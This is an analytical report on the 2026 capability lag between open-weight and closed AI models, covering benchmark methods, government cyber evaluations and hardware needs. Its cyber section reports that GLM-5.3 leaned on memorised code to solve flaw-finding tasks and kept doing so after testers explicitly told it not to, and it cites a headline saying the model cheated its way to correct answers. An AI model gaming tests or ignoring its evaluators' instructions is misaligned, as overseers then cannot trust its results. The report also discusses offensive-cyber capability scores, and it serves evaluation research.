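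### Public and private benchmarks

The highest estimates, of eight to ten months, come from the 17-benchmark study, which measured about 110 lags using eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The study found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both groups of benchmarks. Because the two groups have no benchmark in common, the analysts took this agreement as a hint that the growth was real.

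The study used the threshold method. Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so the analysts rejected a threshold if they thought an untested model would probably have passed it earlier and changed the lag significantly. They also counted a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair accounted for several thresholds.

Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made the initial judgements and wrote a justification for each. The analysts reviewed them by hand and overruled some, each time accepting a threshold that Claude had rejected. They published the data and the justifications so others can check the choices. A different judge could have kept different thresholds, and it is hard to say whether that would have made the lags longer or shorter.

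The study's threshold method also gives longer lags than an index would for the same models, which explains part of the difference between their estimates. An index compares an open model with the first closed model to reach its score. The threshold method also counts the lower thresholds that no open model had passed before, and closed models usually passed those earlier. For example, V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2. If the study had included that score, it would have recorded a lag of about five months behind the closed models of November 2025, and another of eight or nine months behind an older model that had passed a lower threshold. An index would have recorded only the five-month lag.

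That does not explain why private benchmarks gave longer lags than public ones, since the analysts used the same method for both. A likely reason is that developers of open models train on test material, sometimes by accident. Public questions and answers circulate on the web and end up in training data. Developers can also write thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark without copying its questions. Either would raise scores on public benchmarks more than general ability and make the measured lag too short.

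The main reply is that closed developers can do the same, so only the difference between the two sides affects the lag. The study's analysts speculate that the two sides do differ, because large closed developers have more varied data, more business customers and less need to impress with benchmark scores. If they are right, the lag may be even longer on real work than on private tests, since developers also train on the kinds of task that private tests contain.

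Private and public benchmarks also differ in subject. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, so its data can't show whether open models are further behind on them because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at that kind of reasoning. CAISI's results suggest that secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap, since V4 Pro was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests instead that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. This could be true even if the models had never seen any test questions, though Clark has an interest in the conclusion because Anthropic sells closed models.

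WeirdML, on which open models took so long to match o1-preview, is one of the eight private benchmarks. Its 19 tasks are hard to prepare for, so it is a useful check on the public tests. But the people who run WeirdML also took part in the larger study, so the two results are not independent. The WeirdML analysts also warn in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* that they had very little data and that their conclusions are tentative.

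Artificial Analysis provided a larger test in October 2026, when it rebuilt its Intelligence Index. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, version 5 was the first to rely heavily on tests that are private or have hidden answers, which now make up 60% of the weight. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader under the previous version and 12 points behind under version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best model already available to download scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

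The new index also gives more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long piece of work, so secrecy was not the only change. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but only about half the leaders' scores on two harder tests. A wide gap in points does not necessarily mean a long lag. The company launched the Progress Index alongside version 5, and when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out a week later, Raschka found the model just 64 days behind on that index.

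### Self-reported scores, hosting and prompts

When developers release a model, they tend to report the benchmarks that show it at its best, and a lag calculated from those will be too short. This selection is more of a problem than exaggerated scores. The numbers DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro seem to have been accurate, since CAISI reproduced the GPQA Diamond result on its own servers.

Z.ai, for example, said GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model of its time, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

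Self-reported scores also affect the historical record, though the direction of the error is less clear. In the 17-benchmark study, about 70% of the results for GSM8K, an early test of school mathematics, came from developers' own reports, which did not all use the same settings. Both closed and open developers reported their own scores, so their choices may have moved both the start and end dates of a lag. The study's newer data are better, partly because Epoch AI now runs several of the public tests itself.

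Hosting problems also make open models look worse than they are. Evaluators with private questions do not want to send them to a developer's servers, so they often use an open model hosted by another company that promises to keep no data. These hosts sometimes introduce bugs or use cheaper settings that slightly reduce a model's accuracy. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index to track it. Poor hosting lengthens the measured lag most on private benchmarks, where the longest lags appear.

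But hosting cannot explain CAISI's figures. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings, and checked its set-up against the developers' published results. It still found that V4 Pro lagged by eight months and GLM-5.2 by six.

Evaluators may also fail to draw out the full ability of a model they know less well, a problem called weak elicitation. For mathematics questions, Z.ai supplies a short prompt that tells GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer. When CAISI tested the model without this prompt, its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt could have reported a weakness in mathematics that came mostly from formatting.

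Limits on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can read and write also matter. CAISI allowed each model the equivalent of a million tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified, where it notes that its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. DeepSeek credits V4 Pro's results on reasoning tests to longer reasoning, so a tight limit might lower its scores more than its rivals'. On the other hand, CAISI ran closed models through the same simple agent software as the others, rather than through products such as Claude Code, which their developers have tuned for them. Using the same software is fair in one sense, but it doesn't guarantee that every model performs at its best.

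For its July assessment, CAISI also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their capability scores. That is the right choice for comparing what the models can do, but it overstates the lag between open models and the versions of closed models that ordinary customers can use, at least in fields such as hacking, where the safeguards often intervene.

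### Saturation, luck and unreleased models

A weaker model can appear to have caught up when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly. In CAISI's results from December 2025, DeepSeek's original R1 and Anthropic's Opus 4 had similar scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, at 87.5% and 90.2%. But on SWE-Bench Verified, R1 scored 25.4% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

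Models now saturate benchmarks quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Evaluators respond by replacing their tests. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis removed three, including MMLU-Pro and the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, on which GPT-5.2 had scored almost 97%.

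Item response theory reduces the problem, because tasks that every strong model solves have little influence on the estimated gap between those models. The estimate then depends on the few tasks that remain difficult. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so V4 Pro's five-point lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to one or two questions.

Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck and tends to lengthen the measured lag. The 17-benchmark study did not correct for this. Its analysts suggest that an approach like the Epoch Capabilities Index could help estimate the effect, since a lucky result on one test has less influence on a score that combines many.

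Early access to supposedly private tests also favours closed models. OpenAI has had access to the FrontierMath problems. Evaluators also have to send questions to closed models through the developer's interface, so ARC-AGI questions have passed through closed developers' servers. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed the thresholds too early and the private lag would be too long. This objection applies to only some of the private benchmarks, though, because the study's audit did not find the same problem with WeirdML, the trick questions of SimpleBench or the time-horizon tests of the research organisation METR.

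Models that closed developers have built but not released would make the true lag longer. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also calculates that Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days after Anthropic's Mythos finished training, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. SemiAnalysis concludes that long delays are nothing new, so they do not explain why the measured lag has changed.

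The size of the lag also depends on how long open and closed developers each take to release a finished model. Suppose a closed developer waits four months after training and an open one waits one month. If their releases are four months apart, their models were finished seven months apart. Release dates are the right comparison for people who want to know what the public can use, but working out what the leading laboratories can already do internally would require completion dates, which the laboratories rarely publish.

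### Measuring one era at a time

SemiAnalysis argues against using one set of tests for the whole history of language models. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their day, developers work on it until it is saturated, and then the field switches to new benchmarks. SemiAnalysis divides the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and picks benchmarks that mattered in each. It then measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

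In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1 on SemiAnalysis's combined score. The original DeepSeek R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, and the updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025. The threshold method gives 4.3 months for the same episode because it counts the thresholds that the original R1 passed in January. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. SemiAnalysis sees a pattern of catch-up time halving with each era.

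The advice about benchmarks is sound, but three eras are too few to establish a pattern of halving. The result also depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of an era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, but the firm started the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because experts considered it more reliable in use. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to six, a drop of much less than half.

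This approach also stops counting time once an open model matches the first closed model of an era, even if closed models have improved a lot by then. It therefore measures how quickly others copy a breakthrough, rather than the gap between the best open and closed models on a given day.

SemiAnalysis chose newer tests for the agentic era to limit memorisation, but these tests can still overstate open models' abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the firm's combined measure, yet its staff kept using Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to benchmarks being a weak guide to real work. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 likewise found that Kimi K3 seemed level with the frontier at first, but rejected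 that conclusion after examining the benchmarks more closely.

### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the gap looked fairly steady on Artificial Analysis's index while CAISI showed it widening.

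The objection is stronger because outsiders cannot check some of the evidence. CAISI wrote PortBench, keeps its questions secret and had published only a brief description of it by July 2026. CAISI also wrote CTF-Archive-Diamond, but that test is public. Committing to a list of tests before seeing the results prevents one kind of cherry-picking, but an agency could still choose tests it expected Chinese models to fail.

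Secrecy has a purpose, however. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that no model has seen. He is right, though Scale has a commercial interest in saying so. If the agency published PortBench for everyone to check, developers could train on it and it would stop being a held-out test. A practical compromise would be to let independent evaluators run it under a confidentiality agreement.

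There is little sign that CAISI tilted the scores themselves in favor of American models. It used Z.ai's own prompt when that improved GLM-5.2's mathematics results, and it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores for the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points below the official ones, partly because it averages the tasks differently.

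The best support for CAISI comes from SemiAnalysis, which used different benchmarks and also found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months. A private research firm has no obvious reason to share the Commerce Department's bias. The eight-month lag for V4 Pro has no comparable confirmation, and it depends more on tests that outsiders cannot run.

Groups that favour open models have published estimates too. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser. That is within the range other evaluators have found, and Mozilla's preference for open software is no more reason to dismiss it than CAISI's position is to dismiss its eight-month estimate.

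### What each estimate is good for

A developer's own scores are a poor basis for estimating the lag, because the developer chose the tests. They are still useful for learning what a new model does best and for checking that a host is running it properly.

General indices are better for following the lag over time because they apply one procedure to many models. Epoch AI's averages of three and four months come from such indices, as does Raschka's series on the Progress Index. These indices rely on a broad mix of tests, some public, and probably understate how far behind open models are on unfamiliar work. The shorter figures may be realistic for a company that wants a model for routine tasks similar to those in the benchmarks, but the company would learn more from trying the models on its own work.

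The private benchmarks and CAISI's evaluations are the better guide to the lag on unfamiliar problems and long agentic tasks, although the tests are few and there are doubts about some of them. These sources suggest a lag of six to ten months in mid-2026. The upper end is less certain because the threshold method counts long-standing gaps and some closed developers have had early access to the questions.

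The era comparisons and the lags on individual tests are the better starting point for estimating how soon a particular new ability will spread, because an average over dozens of benchmarks can stay at four months while open models take a year to match one important skill.

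## Is the lag the same for every kind of task?

Estimates of the lag in single fields in 2026 vary more than estimates of the overall lag. By Dborin's figures, open models were one or two months behind on Artificial Analysis's coding index. Most estimates for cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks, are between four and seven months. On a test of visual reasoning, the lag was about seven months.

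Some of this variation comes from differences in the tests and in the models' release dates rather than from the fields. The evidence is best for cyber, because several evaluators have estimated the lag separately and two of them ran both short and long tasks on the same models.

### Short cyber tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, AISI published its first public comparison of the cyber capabilities of open and closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when released.

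AISI gave both models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require only a technical background, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in security, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight call for an expert with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

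GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to include older models in the comparison. When it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

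The second run was a useful check, because token limits can change cyber results more than several months of progress do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured time horizons on 291 cyber tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The researchers found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress:

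log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months.

The same study puts open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Since that is also the doubling time, open models could on average handle cyber tasks about half as long as those closed models could handle at the same date.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where a model has to complete 32 steps in order across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months.

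AISI gives less weight to the network results for two reasons. It has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. And when a model stalls, the number of completed steps doesn't show whether it lacked the security knowledge for the next step or could no longer follow a long plan.

The seven-month figure is also sensitive to small changes in performance. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If it had gone somewhat further, its nearest match would have been Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.5, and the lag would have been four months instead of almost seven.

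AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 results suggest that the lag has shortened, but for 2025 AISI published only that range, so outsiders can't check how much of the change is due to the particular models tested. AISI also says that it did little to tune its set-up for open models and so probably underestimates them slightly.

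AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two open models released that summer provide some evidence about this.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities, based on The Last Ones and a public benchmark called ExploitBench.

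ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can write programs that take advantage of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

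The joint assessment doesn't express the gap in months, but an earlier CAISI report implies a minimum. That report, published two weeks before, gave ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, two closed models from April. Kimi K3 had not caught up with them three months later, so the gap was at least three months. The two reports' scores may not be exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one, but that difference is too small to change the conclusion.

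On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs and averaged about 15 in the other nine. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the network, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks.

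Kimi K3's cyber results were weak for a model that had looked level with the closed frontier on some general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this mismatch with allegations of distillation. But the evidence on the model's cyber ability is thin, because the way Moonshot hosted it allowed the two institutes to run only a few tests. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, and that score has a wider confidence interval than those of the other models.

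Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3, which did much better. According to the company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. Even within cybersecurity, an open model may therefore have no measurable lag at finding flaws but a substantial one at exploiting them.

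GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a similarly small gap in Anthropic's own ExploitBench tests, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a separate internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 could do.

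On ExploitBench, an open model took four to five months after Mythos Preview to repeat the jump that AISI had warned about. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, likewise concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview at building exploits have arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may gain if people see open models as dangerous. Z.ai's own figure leads to much the same conclusion, though Z.ai would want to show its model at its best.

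Epoch AI estimates a longer lag using the Cyber ECI, a cyber version of its capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index, scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. This doesn't contradict the ExploitBench result, since a model can match Mythos Preview at building exploits and be further behind in other cyber skills.

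The estimates do not show that the lag is longer in cyber than in general. The cyber lag of six to seven months is longer than Epoch AI's general estimate of four months, but under Epoch's strict rule for catching up, the general lag is six months. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than overall. The model was level with Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of four months, but only level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six.

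### Irregular's multi-stage scenarios

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has run the same three sets of tests on successive open models. Atomic Tasks are short and self-contained. CyScenarioBench consists of attack scenarios in which each stage depends on the one before. FrontierCyber tasks require open-ended research on real software.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. GLM-5.2 showed comparable technical depth on the short tasks. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, often completing an early stage and then failing to continue, while the three closed models did better. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was difficulty sustaining a long attack, rather than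 a lack of technical skill.

Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete one of the scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It also recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. Neither model solved anything on FrontierCyber. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

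These results allow a rough estimate of the lag. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began solving scenarios in early 2026. Help Net Security traces the closed models' progress to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first to succeed, Kimi K3 followed about seven months later. That is close to GLM-5.2's lag on AISI's simulated network, but the date of a first success depends heavily on luck.

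Irregular also found a problem with some shorter tests, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. The remembered code sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

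Memory can make a model look better at finding flaws than it would be on unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, and the published figures don't show whether open models do so more.

### Long tasks outside cyber

Mozilla fitted separate trend lines for open and closed models to METR's time horizons, which are measured at a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware describes the result as a lag of about 4.4 months. Closed models could handle tasks that take human experts eight to 12 hours, and open models reach the same length about four months later. On Mozilla's fit, the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

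Those doubling times imply that open models will soon overtake closed ones. Measured back along the closed trend, a lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month on closed models, so they would catch up in about 11 months. Measured forward along the open trend, the lag is 1.1 doublings, and catching up would take about 15 months.

There is good reason to doubt that this will happen. Small errors in either doubling time would change the date a lot, and Dborin's forecast of a tie in December 2026 had already failed after a similar extrapolation. The trend for open models is also only as reliable as the number of open models METR has tested. Tom's Hardware gives no count. METR's results may also understate the open models slightly, because it runs them through outside hosts, according to *How far behind are open models?*

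The 4.4-month estimate is more useful than the forecast. If open models were generally much further behind on long tasks, Mozilla's fit to METR's data should show a lag well above the usual four to six months, but it does not.

Other evidence on long tasks is mixed. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and the evaluator vals.ai runs it with the same software for every model. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.7 on this test and trailed Opus 4.8 by about four points. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting whole programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Because only Terminal-Bench is public, the difference between the two results could be due to training on public tasks as much as to the kind of work.

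Mozilla, which favours open models, found that they matched closed models on coding, following instructions and general knowledge but trailed on reasoning and complex agentic tasks. These findings come from the first edition of its survey, from July 2026, which Carey (2026) summarises in *Mozilla Report*.

### Visual reasoning, biology and chemistry

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes how its test of visual and spatial reasoning began. The team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The later benchmark uses 60 photos from three furniture builds. By September 2026, the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind.

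This is a small test. If each photo counts as one question, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of about six points. The best score rose by about five points a month, so chance alone could easily move the measured lag by a month or more. The test also covers only one kind of visual problem, and open models could be closer on others, such as reading charts or medical images. Still, a seven-month lag suggests that an index made up mostly of text questions may miss a weakness in visual reasoning.

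There seems to be no published estimate of the lag in biology or chemistry. Such an estimate would be important because governments worry about AI helping people to make biological or chemical weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in these fields, on writing laboratory protocols and on solving problems in the lab. Those results cover the frontier as a whole and do not show when open models reached the same level.

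CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured the model's willingness to answer. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could have scored high by giving detailed but wrong advice.

The closest evidence on ability comes from two science tests that cover biology and chemistry as well as physics. On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview, with standard errors of about three points. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 91.4%, while the three closed models in CAISI's table scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. Open models therefore seem fairly close on difficult written questions. But the tests include no laboratory work, and CAISI does not report biology and chemistry results separately.

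CAISI's three mathematics contests are too saturated to reveal a lag. GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best closed score on each, but every model scored at least 95%.

### Is the lag longer on long, multi-step work?

The table lists the lags for particular fields. Most are differences between release dates, but the figures from Epoch AI, Lyptus and Mozilla come from broader comparisons of open and closed models.

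| Field | Test | Open model | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Artificial Analysis's coding index (Dborin) | Best open models | Closed frontier | 1–2 months |
| Cyber, short tasks | AISI, 70 tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber, short tasks | AISI, 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Cyber, exploit building | ExploitBench (Kumari) | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |
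| Cyber, several tests | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber, several tests | Cyber ECI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Cyber, time horizon | Lyptus, 291 tasks (The Decoder) | Open models together | Closed models together | 5.7 months |
| Cyber, long tasks | AISI, 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber, long tasks | AISI, 32-step network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |
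| Cyber, long tasks | First CyScenarioBench success (Irregular) | Kimi K3 | Probably GPT-5.2 | About 7 months |
| Long tasks | METR time horizons, Mozilla's fit (Tom's Hardware) | Open trend | Closed trend | 4.4 months |
| Visual reasoning | Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best open models | Closed frontier | About 7 months |
| Biology, chemistry | None | – | – | No estimate |

Within cyber, lags are longer on long tasks than on short ones. Errors accumulate over a long task, which turns a small difference in reliability into a large gap in scores, but this alone does not explain the longer lags. Suppose a single error ruins a 32-step run. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about half its runs (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only about a fifth (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

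The lag is not necessarily longer on long tasks. If an open model were as reliable at each step as a closed model released four months earlier, both would finish the same share of long runs, and the lag would be four months on short and long tasks alike. The lag is longer on long tasks only if the open model matches an older closed model on short tasks but does worse than that same model on tasks with many steps.

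AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in GLM-5.2. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind on the network after step 11. In Irregular's tests, it showed similar technical depth to Opus 4.6 on short tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, where Opus 4.6 did better. V4 Pro also lagged less on AISI's short tasks (five months) than on the network (more than seven). These comparisons are stronger evidence than the table as a whole because each one uses the same models and evaluator and changes only the kind of task.

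One possible reason is that developers of open models can copy individual skills more easily than they can train a model to work reliably for hours. Another is that the test set-up did not bring out the open models' full ability, which would lower their scores more on long tasks. AISI said it did not optimise its set-up for open models, so this second explanation remains possible.

The evidence for an extra lag on long tasks is still limited to two evaluators and a few models, all in cyber. AISI's extra lag for GLM-5.2 is the interval between two consecutive Opus releases, and Irregular's is based on only a few scenarios. Outside cyber, Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months suggests no extra lag. The furniture test shows that open models can be seven months behind even on problems that don't involve long chains of action.

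The pattern may also be temporary. Open models improved quickly on long cyber tasks over the summer of 2026, from no completed scenarios for GLM-5.2 in June to three for GLM-5.3, released in August. But closed models had improved too, and by July the best of them finished AISI's network in most runs.

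## When does the same capability run on ordinary hardware?

Epoch AI's average lag of four months for early 2026 compares models that run in data centres. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months likewise compares hosted services, as Tom's Hardware points out. Anyone can download the best open models, but few people own a machine that can run them. Unless they rent hardware, private users therefore wait longer for a given capability than these figures suggest. The wait also affects safety, because while people rely on a company to host an open model, that company can watch for misuse.

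### What Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), downloaded the weights and measured them at 1,561 GB. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the weights come already compressed to 4 bits each, and at 16 bits they would fill about 5.6 TB. NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so holding even the compressed weights would take 49 cards.

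vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its *Kimi K3* gives a minimum of eight GB300s, which are among NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre chips, or eight comparable AMD chips. It recommends several machines for production traffic. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 16 GB200s or 32 older H200s for a single copy of the model, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more accelerators. These set-ups probably differ so much because they assume different chips and numbers of users.

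Hyperstack also ran the model on 32 H100s, older chips that vLLM's instructions do not cover, at $64 an hour. A month of continuous use would cost about $46,000, which many companies but very few individuals could afford.

### One server and one GPU

Mozilla's September 2026 report compares the best open models that fit on different sizes of hardware, using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index scores from 1 September. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40. Tom's Hardware puts these 10 and 23 points below the top score, which implies a top score of about 63. The best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader, so it scored about 60.

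The dated series in *How far behind is open-source AI?* allows a rough conversion into months. GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51, in early March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by mid-June. A closed model must therefore have first reached 52.6 between those dates, which puts the best one-server model about three to six months behind on 1 September. Six months is more likely than three, because Kimi K3 and Fable 5 both seem to have scored two or three points higher in Mozilla's data than they did in July. If other models' scores rose too, 52.6 would be close to GPT-5.4's level.

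By the same reasoning, being limited to one server adds at most about three months to the best open model's lag. It may add nothing for someone with the newest equipment, because one server can hold eight NVIDIA B300 chips, which Hyperstack reports is enough to run Kimi K3.

The series has no date for a score of 40, but closed models had already passed 51 by early March, so the best one-GPU model was at least six months behind, and possibly much more. "One GPU" need not mean a gaming card. Tom's Hardware's example of a single-GPU model, Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines, needs at least 180 GB on a B300.

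The gap also shows up in practical work. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, tested self-hosted and commercial models on 64 real coding tasks. The frontier model solved 40, and the model that fit on a single GPU solved about a third. The biggest open model matched the frontier model but needed a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

### Epoch AI's consumer GPU estimate

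The main estimate for consumer hardware comes from Epoch AI. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

They first worked out how large a model each card could hold. The card's memory has to fit the weights, a cache that grows with the length of the text, and some overhead for the software. They assumed 4-bit weights, which take about 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice, and a text of about 8,000 tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, this gives

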